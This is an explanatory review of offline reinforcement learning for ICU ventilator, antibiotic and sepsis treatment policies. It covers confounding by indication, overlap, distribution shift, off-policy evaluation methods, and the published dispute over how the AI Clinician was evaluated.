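# Ventilation and antibiotic policies learned from intensive-care records: confounding, distribution shift and clinician oversight

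## How a treatment policy is learned from intensive-care records

Intensive care units (ICUs) treat patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Doctors adjust ventilators, drugs and fluids many times a day, and the hospital's computers record each adjustment alongside blood pressures, blood tests and other measurements from the same hours. Since at least 2017, researchers have trained software on these records, hoping to find better treatments than the patients received. Most use offline reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions whose results come late, and "offline" means that the software learns from a fixed set of past records without trying treatments on patients. It produces a policy, which is a rule that gives a treatment for each recorded state of a patient.

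Researchers have tried to learn policies for several treatments from intensive-care records, including ventilator settings and antibiotics. Patients can receive too little or too much of either, and the right amount differs between patients and changes over the course of an illness. Fixed protocols handle this variation poorly, which is why a learned policy is appealing. However, the evidence is limited because the records show what earlier doctors chose to do but include only the reasons that someone wrote down.

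### The ventilator and the antibiotic

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Its operator sets the size of each breath (tidal volume), the pressure that stays in the lungs after each breath out (positive end-expiratory pressure, or PEEP), and the fraction of oxygen in the inspired air (FiO₂), from the 21% of room air to 100%. PEEP keeps the small air sacs in the lungs from collapsing.

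Any of these can damage the lung, as *Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury* (Merola, Battaglini and colleagues, 2026) explains. In acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammatory failure of the lungs, much of the lung holds no air, so a breath of ordinary size goes into the small part that still does and overstretches it. With too little PEEP, air sacs collapse and reopen at every breath, and the shearing disrupts their lining. Too much PEEP overstretches the parts that were already open and raises the pressure in the chest, which hinders the return of blood to the heart. Stretch and shear also set off inflammation that can reach the kidneys, liver and brain. *Ventilator-induced lung injury in rat models* explains that high inspired oxygen can also create free radicals that injure tissue.

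Doctors limit lung damage from ventilation with a few rules of thumb. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual ones: a tidal volume of about 6 ml per kilogram of predicted body weight (calculated from height and sex), and a plateau pressure (the pressure in the lungs at the end of a breath in) below 30 cmH₂O. They also cite a study in which only 37–42% of patients received ventilation within lung-protective limits. Some of that gap is surely room for improvement, but a doctor who departs from the guideline may have a reason that isn't in the record. The limits are also rough, because parts of a lung can suffer damaging pressure even when the ventilator's readings stay within the limits, according to *Ventilator-Associated Lung Injury*.

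For antibiotics, the decisions are which drug to give, how much, and when to start, change or stop. The same standard dose produces different blood concentrations in different critically ill patients. In sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection), fluid leaking from blood vessels and fluid infused by doctors both dilute water-soluble drugs. The kidneys, which remove many of these drugs, may fail or work unusually fast. *Rising Carbapenem MICs and Clinical Dose Optimization* reports a pooled estimate from 70 studies that 39% of critically ill patients clear drugs through the kidneys at this fast rate, and adds that their serum creatinine, the routine blood test of kidney function, can look normal. Too low a dose may leave the infection alive, while too high a dose can injure the kidneys and nervous system.

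*Early piperacillin exposure during continuous infusion in critically ill patients* (Conseil, Lakbar and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely concentrations of piperacillin, a common broad-spectrum antibiotic, vary between patients. Among 350 patients in one French ICU, 30% were below the target range of 80–160 mg per litre on the first day, 35% were within it and 35% were above it. The three groups received nearly the same median daily dose, about 184 mg per kilogram, but their kidney function differed. Median creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, was 129 ml per minute in the patients below the range and 26 in those above it.

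### What the databases hold

Much of the research draws on four databases that qualified researchers can obtain. MIMIC comes from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) introduced its current version, which holds measurements, orders, diagnoses, procedures, treatments and free-text notes, with names removed. *M3* reports that it includes 94,458 ICU stays. The eICU database covers many more hospitals over a shorter period. *BOLD* reports over 200,000 admissions at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The two European databases are smaller. *A guide to sharing open healthcare data* lists 33,905 admissions for HiRID, from Switzerland (2008–2016), and 23,106 for AmsterdamUMCdb, from the Netherlands (2003–2016).

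Researchers usually measure how ill a patient is with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. It gives each of six organ systems (brain, lungs, heart and circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting) 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24. Its designers intended it to describe organ failure, not to predict death, as Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, but it predicts death moderately well. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, which presents the first revision in 30 years, drew on 3.34 million patient encounters and reports an accuracy of 0.77 for the old score and 0.79 for the new one. Accuracy here is the chance that a patient who died had scored higher than one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score therefore misses much of what makes one patient more likely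 to die than another, and a doctor at the bedside can see some of what it misses.

### One patient as a chain of decisions

In a hypothetical case, a woman with pneumonia and a predicted body weight of 60 kg is put on a ventilator during the night. At eight in the morning, her oxygen saturation is 89%, her heart rate is 110 and her SOFA score is 9. These values, along with her age, blood test results and other data, make up her **state**. The doctor's **action** is to raise PEEP from 8 to 12 cmH₂O and leave the tidal volume at 360 ml. If the data are in four-hour steps, she has a new state at noon, perhaps with a saturation of 94%, and the doctor takes a new action. The sequence ends when she leaves the unit or dies.

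A **reward** is a number that researchers assign to what happens at each step. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used zero at every step except the last, where survival earned +100 and death −100. The **return** is the sum of the rewards along the chain. Later rewards are usually discounted, which means multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma), slightly below 1, once for every step of waiting. If γ is 0.95, survival 13 steps away is worth about 51 and death about −51. Discounting therefore makes a late death count as less bad than an early one, and a quick recovery as better than a slow one, even if nobody intended this. Other designs add rewards before the last step. The ventilator study by Yu and colleagues, for instance, includes a term for the pressure that stretches the lung, because mortality alone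 misses early injury.

A policy, often written π, maps states to actions, and its value is the average return that patients would have if treated under it. The **behaviour policy** is how the doctors in the records treated their patients. Nobody wrote it down as a rule, so researchers estimate it as frequencies, such as "in states like this one, doctors raised PEEP 30% of the time".

The learned policy can depend on how researchers define the patient's state. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the measurements of sepsis patients into 100 clusters, treated each cluster as a state and learned a policy. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, using the same data and algorithm, the new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. Yu and colleagues leave the current ventilator settings out of the state, reasoning that the patient's physiology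 already reflects them. That is debatable, because an oxygen saturation of 92% indicates much worse lung function in a patient breathing 90% oxygen than in one breathing 40%.

Q-learning is the basic method for finding a policy from such chains. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a: the return to expect if the patient in state s gets action a now and the best available action at every later step. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the update that it applies to every step it processes:

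Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next state, and maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among all actions a′ in that state. The bracket is the gap between the target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), and the previous estimate in the table. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap the update closes. Suppose the estimate for raising PEEP at eight o'clock is 20, no reward follows, and the best estimate at noon is 30. With γ at 0.95, the target is 28.5 and the gap is 8.5, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 20.85. Over many passes through many patients' records, these updates carry information about who survived from the last step back to the first. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

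Q-learning is mathematically guaranteed to reach the right values if it tries every action in every state infinitely often, with a suitable learning rate and way of exploring. A survey of healthcare applications by Yu and colleagues describes one common way of exploring, which is to usually take the action that looks best but, with a small probability, take a random one. A program can do this over millions of rounds of a game. But at a probability of 5%, with a decision every four hours, a ventilated patient would get a random setting about every three days. The ventilator study mentioned above distinguishes 13,440 combinations of settings, many of them dangerous for a given patient.

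Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, call the risks of such exploration unjustifiable outside a formal trial. A randomised trial also assigns treatment by chance, but only among a few options that doctors already find acceptable, and with monitoring for harm. Few learned policies have reached a trial. Of the 50 healthcare studies of offline learning that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three had tested their models prospectively in people and two in simulators. The other 45 relied on old records alone, using off-policy evaluation or cruder comparisons to estimate how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody used on them.

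The update uses the highest Q-value among all possible actions, including ones that no doctor took in that state, whose values are extrapolated. Some of these estimates will be too high, the maximum selects the highest, and the update carries the error back to earlier steps. An agent that learns by playing a game would discover the error when it tried the action, but an agent that learns only from records cannot try it. Conservative methods lower the value of actions that the records do not support, which addresses this problem but not others.

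### When records can reveal a better policy

Statisticians worked on the same task before it was called reinforcement learning. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, solve it by working backwards. They find the best last treatment for every possible history, then the best next-to-last treatment assuming the best last one will follow, and so on to the start. They also state explicitly the assumptions that must hold for the result to be valid.

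One condition is that there is no unmeasured confounder at any step. An unmeasured confounder is something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome but is missing from the data. In Wang and Tom's notation, the treatment at step j must be independent of the patient's potential outcomes (what would have happened to her under each possible course of treatment), given all the measurements and treatments up to that point. This means that among patients with the same recorded history, who got which treatment must be as good as random. The condition is hard to meet because it applies at every step. Suppose a doctor saw a patient struggling for breath some hours after admission, changed the ventilator settings for that reason, and recorded only the settings. Adjusting for how ill the patient was on admission would not remove this confounding.

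Another condition is **overlap**, also called positivity, which requires that patients with a given history sometimes received each treatment being compared. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025) describes how overlap fails in practice when treatment rules are nearly deterministic or when hardly anyone received a particular course of treatment. Gottesman and colleagues encountered this problem with their learned sepsis policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the highest SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm therefore had evidence of poor outcomes under aggressive treatment and almost no data on minimal treatment, and it ranked minimal treatment higher.

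Formally, overlap requires only that a treatment have a probability above zero. A treatment that one patient in 10,000 received meets this definition, but that is too few cases to estimate its effect. The problem is worse for long courses of treatment. If doctors agree with a policy half the time at each of 13 steps, independently, only about one patient in 8,000 is treated according to the policy throughout. Overlap is also hard to achieve together with the condition about confounders. Each measurement added to the state makes a hidden confounder less likely, but it also makes it harder to find two patients who are alike in everything recorded and received different treatments.

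The treatment must also be well defined, so that the recorded outcome is the outcome of the recorded treatment, an assumption statisticians call consistency. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner* treats this assumption as uncontroversial when the treatment is clear and does not vary in ways the model ignores. Those conditions are hard to meet with ICU data. Gottesman and colleagues, following common practice, divided fluid doses into no dose and four ranges, so every dose in the top range counts as the same treatment, however large. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that a recorded action may be a treatment that was ordered rather than one that was delivered. Limiting the actions an algorithm can choose from can also distort its recommendations. When Gottesman and colleagues let an algorithm decide only about intubation (placing the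 breathing tube), it recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared once the researchers added fluids and blood-pressure drugs to the choices.

Wang and Tom's tutorial makes two further assumptions that are hard to justify in an ICU. The first is that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which is doubtful for antibiotics because they promote resistant bacteria that spread between patients. The second is that deaths during follow-up can be set aside, which is not possible in a study of ventilation.

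Researchers can check overlap by counting how often similar patients received each treatment, but they need clinical knowledge to judge whether the data include every confounder. Gottesman and colleagues stress that statistics alone cannot show this.

### Severity left out: a worked example

Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, who die more often, so the treatment's apparent effect includes the effect of being sicker. Epidemiologists call this **confounding by indication**, because the reason for the treatment (the indication) is also a cause of the outcome. In an invented example of how this can mislead, 200 patients need ventilation, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors choose between a high and a low setting and prefer the high one for severe cases.

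| | High setting | Low setting |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 patients, 32 die (40%) | 20 patients, 10 die (50%) |
| Mild | 20 patients, 2 die (10%) | 80 patients, 12 die (15%) |
| All | 100 patients, 34 die (34%) | 100 patients, 22 die (22%) |

The high setting does better among both severe and mild patients, but looks far worse in the bottom row, which combines the two groups. That row mostly compares severe patients with mild ones, because 80 of the 100 patients on the high setting were severe cases, compared with 20 of the 100 on the low setting.

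If the data include severity, and if the choice of setting within each severity group was otherwise as good as random, the learner has two states, severe and mild, and selects the high setting in both. Under that policy, 40 of the 100 severe patients and 10 of the 100 mild patients would die, a total of 50 deaths compared with 56 under the doctors.

Without the severity column, all 200 patients fall into one state. With a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, Q is 0.66 for the high setting and 0.78 for the low one, so the learned policy gives everybody the low setting. From the records, the researchers would expect 44 of the 200 patients (22%) to die, 12 fewer than under the doctors. In fact, half of the severe patients and 15% of the mild ones would die, which is 65 deaths in total and nine more than under the doctors.

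Ten times as many records would give the same wrong answer with more confidence. A conservative method, which lowers the estimated value of rare actions, would not help either, because 100 patients received each setting. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, an ICU study that used conservative Q-learning (a common method of this type), acknowledges that the method cannot remove bias caused by how doctors selected treatments. Zhao makes the same point about offline algorithms in general.

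Real databases contain severity scores, but opinions differ on how much confounding remains after researchers adjust for them. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner* considers it reasonable to assume no hidden confounders when patient histories include what drives treatment choice, and adds that modern datasets increasingly do. For ventilation, the evidence suggests otherwise. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of mechanical ventilation on in-hospital deaths among the patients who received it, adjusting for age, sex, SOFA score and physiological signals. In all three databases, including MIMIC-III and AmsterdamUMCdb, ventilation appeared to clearly raise mortality. They take this as a near-certain sign that the data lack confounders, such as breathing difficulty that the doctor saw but did not record. Their inference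 assumes that ventilation does not, on average, kill the patients who receive it, which few doctors would dispute.

Another missing variable is the decision to stop trying to cure a patient and provide only comfort care. Doctors then withdraw support, and the patient usually dies. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, observe that ICU data carry no label for this decision, so a withdrawal looks like any other reduction in dose. They trained a model to imitate doctors' doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, then raised only the recorded lactate (a blood marker of poorly supplied tissue). Guidelines call for more support as lactate rises, but the model's doses fell by about 15% at moderate to high levels. Yet this model had scored better on the standard measures than a second model whose doses rose. Ren and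 Liao attribute the drop to the comfort-care patients, which is plausible, but they cannot confirm it without the missing labels.

Antibiotic records can mislead a learner in a similar way. In the piperacillin study by Conseil and colleagues, 9% of the under-exposed patients died in the ICU, 11% of those on target and 19% of the over-exposed. Poor kidney function was the strongest predictor of over-exposure, and it is also a sign of severe illness, so a learner that ignored it could conclude that low concentrations are safest. A learner with a good measure of kidney function could partly separate the effect of over-exposure from that of severe illness. One that had only serum creatinine would still miss many of the patients who clear the drug too fast.

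### Two ways for the data to stop fitting

Even a policy learned without confounding can fail if the patients it is used to treat differ from those in the records. This mismatch is called **distribution shift**, and it has two sources, which require different tests.

A new hospital or a later period brings different patients and different care. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, treat this as a problem separate from hidden confounders and poor coverage of actions, and note that the three commonly occur together. In the invented table, if 80% of a new hospital's patients are severely ill, deaths under the high setting rise from 25% to 34%, but the low setting would give 43%, so the advice still holds. If the hospital also nurses its patients differently, the table's 40% and 50% may be wrong there, and the order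 of the two settings could reverse. The same problem arises with older records. AmsterdamUMCdb begins in 2003, and ICU drugs have changed since then; *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?* mentions low-dose dopamine, which norepinephrine and vasopressin have replaced.

The other source of distribution shift is the policy itself. Suppose it keeps the woman with pneumonia at a PEEP of 8 where doctors would have gone to 12, and does so again at noon and at four. By evening she may be in a state that hardly any recorded patient reached, because doctors stepped in earlier. The Q-values for that state are estimated from very little data, so the next recommendation is more likely to be wrong, and the one after that starts from a state even less like those in the records. Frost and colleagues describe such errors as compounding until performance eventually collapses. This can happen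 even in the hospital that supplied the data, on the day after the records end.

Records from a different hospital are a fair test of whether a policy suits other patients. Ren and Liao trained their models on MIMIC-III and tested them on MIMIC-IV, but both datasets come from the same Boston hospital, and *BOLD* warns that some patients from 2008 to 2012 may appear in both under identifiers that cannot be linked. No hospital's records, however, contain the patient states that only the new policy would bring about, because doctors chose the treatments. Zhao therefore treats the distance between a policy and past practice as a measure of how much of the proposed treatment remains untested.

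## The AI Clinician for sepsis and the dispute over how it was evaluated

Much of the argument about how to judge a learned treatment policy concerns the AI Clinician, a system that advises on intravenous fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Both treatments can restore blood flow to failing organs, but too much fluid also damages organs, and doctors disagree about how much to give and when to start a vasopressor. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the system and reported that its policy had a higher value than the doctors' own. The dispute is about whether the method used could show that.

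### How the system learned its doses

The researchers trained the AI Clinician on 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. They tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals in a separate American database run by Philips, a maker of medical devices. For each patient, they summarised 48 variables in four-hour steps over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They tried to remove comfort-care patients, who can mislead a learning algorithm, by excluding anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them when the data period ended and died within the next 24 hours. Patients whose doctors withdrew care in other ways remained in the data.

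K-means clustering then reduced every four-hour summary to one of 750 states. The method places 750 centres among the summaries, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Two further states stood for death and discharge. For each of the two treatments, the researchers set five dose levels: none, and four ranges that each held a quarter of the non-zero doses. The policy chooses among the 25 combinations every four hours. The reward was +100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death, with no intermediate rewards and a discount factor γ of 0.99.

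Next, the researchers counted which states followed each treatment. If 40 patients in one state received the same combination and 10 of them were in a second state four hours later, the estimated probability of that move is 0.25. The training data contain roughly 200,000 four-hour steps for 18,750 pairings of state and treatment. That averages about ten per pairing, but doctors favour some treatments, so many pairings have almost no data. The researchers discarded transitions seen fewer than five times, which limited the policy to treatments that doctors gave fairly often.

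Policy iteration used these probabilities to choose which treatment to recommend in each state. It starts from a random policy, calculates the expected return from each state under that policy, switches every state to the treatment with the highest expected return, and repeats the last two steps until no treatment changes.

Because the clusters depend on random starting points, the researchers built 500 models from different random selections of 80% of the MIMIC-III admissions. They scored each policy on the other 20% and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound. Choosing the best of 500 favours policies that scored well by chance, but the researchers did not use the Philips patients to make the choice, so the final test on those patients guards against this.

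In that test, the doctors' policy had a median estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's had 84.5, on a scale from −100 to +100. Taken literally, a value of 84.5 means that at most about 8% of patients would die, compared with the 16.4% of patients in the Philips data who actually died in hospital. So large a difference is a reason to look closely at the method that produced the estimate. Komorowski and colleagues did not predict that deaths would halve, and they noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts at new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce mortality.

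The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the Philips data received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time had doctors followed the system. Mortality was lowest when the doses patients received matched the recommended doses, and rose as the gap widened in either direction.

### Estimating the results of treatment that nobody gave

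For their off-policy evaluation, Komorowski and colleagues used a form of **importance sampling**, which gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the new policy gives treatment a in state s, and b(a | s) the probability that the doctors gave it, estimated from the records. The weight of patient i is

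wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

where ∏ₜ means that the ratios for all the patient's steps are multiplied together. If doctors gave the advised treatment to one in four patients in some state, each of those patients gets a ratio of 4 and stands in for the three who received something else. With N patients and a return Gᵢ for each, the estimated value of the policy is

V = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ

If there is no unmeasured confounder, if overlap holds and if b is right, this estimate is correct on average over many repeated datasets. In any single dataset it can be far off, because a few patients may have enormous weights. The weighted form divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

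V = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

This keeps the estimate within the range of returns that patients had. It also introduces a bias, which shrinks as the data grow. In the extreme case where only one patient has a non-zero weight, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's return, whichever policy is being evaluated.

The **effective sample size** measures how much information remains after weighting:

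ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size of 100 patients is 100 if their weights are equal, but 3.9 if one patient has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1.

Long sequences of decisions make this problem severe. Suppose a database has 17,000 patient records of ten steps each, the policy always gives one definite treatment in each state, and doctors chose that treatment half the time at each step, independently of the other steps. A record that matches the policy at every step has a weight of 2^10, or 1,024, and any other record has a weight of zero. About one record in 1,024 matches throughout, so the estimate rests on about 17 patients. If 2 of them died, the estimated death rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5% to 36%, which is wide enough to include both a very large benefit and serious harm.

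In the same example, an estimate made without weighting can exceed the scale's maximum of 100. If 20 records happen to match instead of 17, and 19 of those patients survive, the unweighted estimate is 108 and the weighted estimate is 90.

Komorowski and colleagues knew that evaluating a policy with one fixed treatment per state would discard most of the records, so they softened the policy for the evaluation. The softened policy gave the advised treatment 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining 24 combinations. No record has a weight of exactly zero under this policy, but the gain is small. In the example, about 170 records have a single mismatch. If doctors gave each of the mismatched treatments 10% of the time, each of those records weighs about 1/475 as much as a full match, and all 170 together weigh about 2% as much as the 17 full matches. The effective sample size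 rises from 17 to about 18.

**Fitted Q-evaluation** (FQE) takes a different approach, by training a model to predict the return that a policy would earn. For every recorded step, it compares the current prediction Q(s, a) with a target, and it adjusts the model to make the average of

[ Q(s, a) − ( r + γ Q_old(s′, π(s′)) ) ]²

as small as possible. Here r is the recorded reward, s′ the next recorded state, π(s′) the treatment that the policy under evaluation would give there, and Q_old the predictions from the previous round. After many rounds, the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the patients' first states is the estimated value. The formula resembles the Q-learning update, but Q-learning uses the treatment with the highest predicted value in the next state, while FQE uses the one that the policy would actually choose.

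FQE does not need any patient's treatment to match the policy at every step. In the example, it can learn from all 170,000 steps, about 85,000 of which show the advised treatment, and it joins parts of different patients' courses into one. This makes its estimates steadier, but it is valid only if the recorded state contains everything about a patient's past that affects their future. Where the policy advises something that the records rarely show, FQE extrapolates, and readers cannot tell from the estimate alone how much of it is extrapolation.

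Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches. They begin with a model's prediction and use importance weights to correct its errors on the recorded patients:

V(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [ rₜ + γV(t+1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ]

V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions, and ρₜ is the ratio π/b for step t. The result is right on average if either the model or the estimate of the doctors' habits is right. When few records match, the correction has little data, and the model's errors remain in the estimate.

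None of these methods removes confounding. In the invented ventilator example, learning without the severity column gave an estimated death rate of 22% under the low setting, when the true rate would have been 32.5%. Importance sampling and FQE also give 22% on those records, so two evaluators that agree may share the same error.

### The critics and the authors' reply

Some of the most damaging evidence appeared earlier in 2018, before the AI Clinician, in a paper by Gottesman and colleagues. Three of the AI Clinician's five authors, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, were co-authors. The team trained a similar sepsis policy on 19,275 patients in MIMIC-III, using 750 states and the same grid of 25 treatments. When they evaluated the learned policy with importance sampling, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps,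 compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always gave the doctors' most common treatment kept only 167 patients, so importance sampling could use at most about 4% of the test data.

Gottesman and colleagues repeated the evaluation on 50 random divisions of the patients, with several estimators. The unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude, far outside the range from −100 to +100. A model-based estimate put the learned policy at 70. After discounting, a policy under which every patient survived would score only about 50, so the model was predicting both no deaths and shorter stays. A weighted doubly robust estimator suggested that the learned policy beat the doctors. A weighted estimator that used no model did not show that advantage, and it ranked a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors first.

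That result arises because, under a policy of no treatment, the only records with any weight are those of patients who received none, and they were mostly less ill. In principle, importance sampling corrects for this. If doctors left one in 100 severely ill patients untreated, that patient would count as 100. But if doctors treated every severely ill patient, no record can represent such patients under the policy, and the estimate applies only to mild cases, without any visible sign of the change. Differences in severity that are missing from the records add to the problem. If two patients had the same recorded state and doctors treated only one, the untreated patient was probably healthier.

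The finding that deaths were fewest when doctors' doses matched the advice was also weak evidence for the AI Clinician. Gottesman and colleagues had plotted deaths against the gap between given and advised doses for their own learned policy, and obtained the same U-shaped curve that later appeared in support of the AI Clinician. Policies of random treatment and no treatment also produced U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors all three curves were indistinguishable. Under the no-treatment policy, the gap is just the dose given, and sicker patients both receive larger doses and die more often. The random and learned policies gave similar curves because most of their possible doses were tiny compared with the largest ones.

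Drawing on these lessons, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) advises readers of such studies to ask whether the algorithm had access to every variable that influenced the doctors, how many patients effectively support the estimate, and whether the policy would behave as intended in practice. It concludes that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice, because more of the records can be used to evaluate a policy close to the doctors' own. This limit is sensible, but it rules out large departures from current practice, which are most of the approach's appeal.

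Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. A figure in the original paper compared the estimated values of four policies across the 500 models, and in most of the models a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues thought that either the model or the evaluation had to be wrong. They blamed importance sampling, which gives almost no weight to a patient whenever the policy and the doctor differ. Deaths among difficult patients could therefore barely count against a policy that treated them differently from the doctors, while the doctors' own score included every death.

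Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system, using 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, 40% of whom died. In one patient's record, mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) was below the recommended 65 mmHg for much of the time between hours 20 and 35, and the rebuilt policy advised no treatment. They attributed such failures partly to the reward, which depends only on survival and so does not directly reward correcting low blood pressure, and partly to the four-hour time steps. They also had doubts about the Philips data, in which receiving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than the system advised made no apparent difference to mortality. In MIMIC-III, patients who received much less fluid than advised had nearly twice the mortality.

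Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied within weeks, in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, and had good answers to several points. The rebuild used a different model on a small, very ill subset of the patients, and it left out those for whom the hard question was whether to start treatment. One patient's chart proves little, especially since that patient's doctors had themselves tolerated a pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours. The reply also makes a strong argument for basing the reward on survival, citing trials in which treatment improved short-term measurements such as urine output or oxygenation but survival got worse. Rewarding only survival makes learning harder, however, because every decision must be judged by a single later outcome.

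The reply addresses unusual treatments by citing the rule that excluded rare transitions. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the advised treatment at least 5% of the time. This shows that the system mostly chose among treatments that doctors use, but it does not make the estimate of the policy's value reliable. If doctors chose the advised treatment only 5% of the time at each of several steps, almost no patient received it at every step. The reply gives no effective sample size.

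The AI Clinician paper also reported a mortality of 22.47% in 2.5 million patient courses simulated under the doctors' policy, compared with 22.5% in the data, as evidence that its model of patients was accurate. This tests the model where it has the most data, so its predictions for a policy that gives vasopressors far more often could still be wrong.

The most important exchange concerned a policy of giving no drugs. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that its high score was an artefact, because the evaluation discards every patient who received a drug and keeps the healthiest. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way, arguing that it would then mostly advise no treatment, when in fact it advises more vasopressor than doctors gave. This argument rules out only the crudest form of the bias, in which a policy scores well by withholding drugs. A policy that recommends plenty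 of drugs is still scored on the patients whose doctors treated them as it advised, and at every dose those may have been the easier cases. Both sides accept that this estimator can rank a plainly harmful policy above the doctors, so outscoring the doctors is weak evidence that a policy is better than theirs.

In their reply, the researchers also conceded a flaw in the dose comparison. The original figure averaged each patient's gap over time, so a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. They called the system a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and said it needed prospective trials. Later bedside studies of the AI Clinician have examined how doctors respond to its advice.

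### When random treatment scores well

Other researchers have since used the same Boston sepsis data to test the underlying methods. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments. They kept the grid of 25 treatments but changed several choices they considered weak. They used the measurements directly instead of clusters, replaced 90-day mortality with death in hospital (which is closer in time to the treatment), and removed patients with gaps in their records. They also removed a state variable that recorded the fluid given in the current step, because it revealed the treatment the policy was supposed to choose.

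The performance of the learning algorithms changed substantially with the evaluation method and the reward. Under some combinations, policies that chose treatments at random scored higher than learned ones. A researcher who tries several evaluation methods and rewards can therefore find a combination that favours almost any policy. Readers cannot detect this unless the study reports simple comparisons, such as random treatment and imitation of doctors. Luo and colleagues found that many studies had omitted these comparisons.

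A simulator built in the same way as the AI Clinician suggests another reason why random treatment can appear to perform reasonably well. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) used the MIMIC-III sepsis data to build a simulator with 716 states for testing algorithms. They allowed a treatment in a state only if the data contained more than 20 examples of it there, compared with the original cut-off of five. In the simulator, 78% of patients survive under random treatment and 88% under the best possible policy. By comparison, about 81% of the real MIMIC-III patients in the AI Clinician study were alive after 90 days.

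The simulator replaces any rare treatment with one that doctors commonly gave in that state, so random treatment is less reckless here than it sounds. The choice among common doses may not matter much for most patients, or the clusters may mix patients with different needs, so that a dose's benefit to some is cancelled out by its harm to others. It is impossible to tell from the records which explanation is right. The 88% is also an upper limit within the simulator. It was found by optimising against the simulator's own probabilities, including some that are too favourable by chance. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the simulator to draw conclusions about medical practice.

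### What newer sepsis studies have changed

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) still used weighted importance sampling to compare a learned policy with doctors on 6,928 MIMIC-IV patients who were not in its training data. The reward combined survival with smaller amounts for changes in the SOFA score during treatment, which partly addresses Jeter and colleagues' complaint about a reward given only at the end. The researchers calculated a confidence interval from 10,000 bootstrap samples, drawing patients at random, with repeats, from the same group. This measures how much the estimate depends on the particular patients with large weights, but it cannot show how a kind of patient who never received the advised treatment would have responded.

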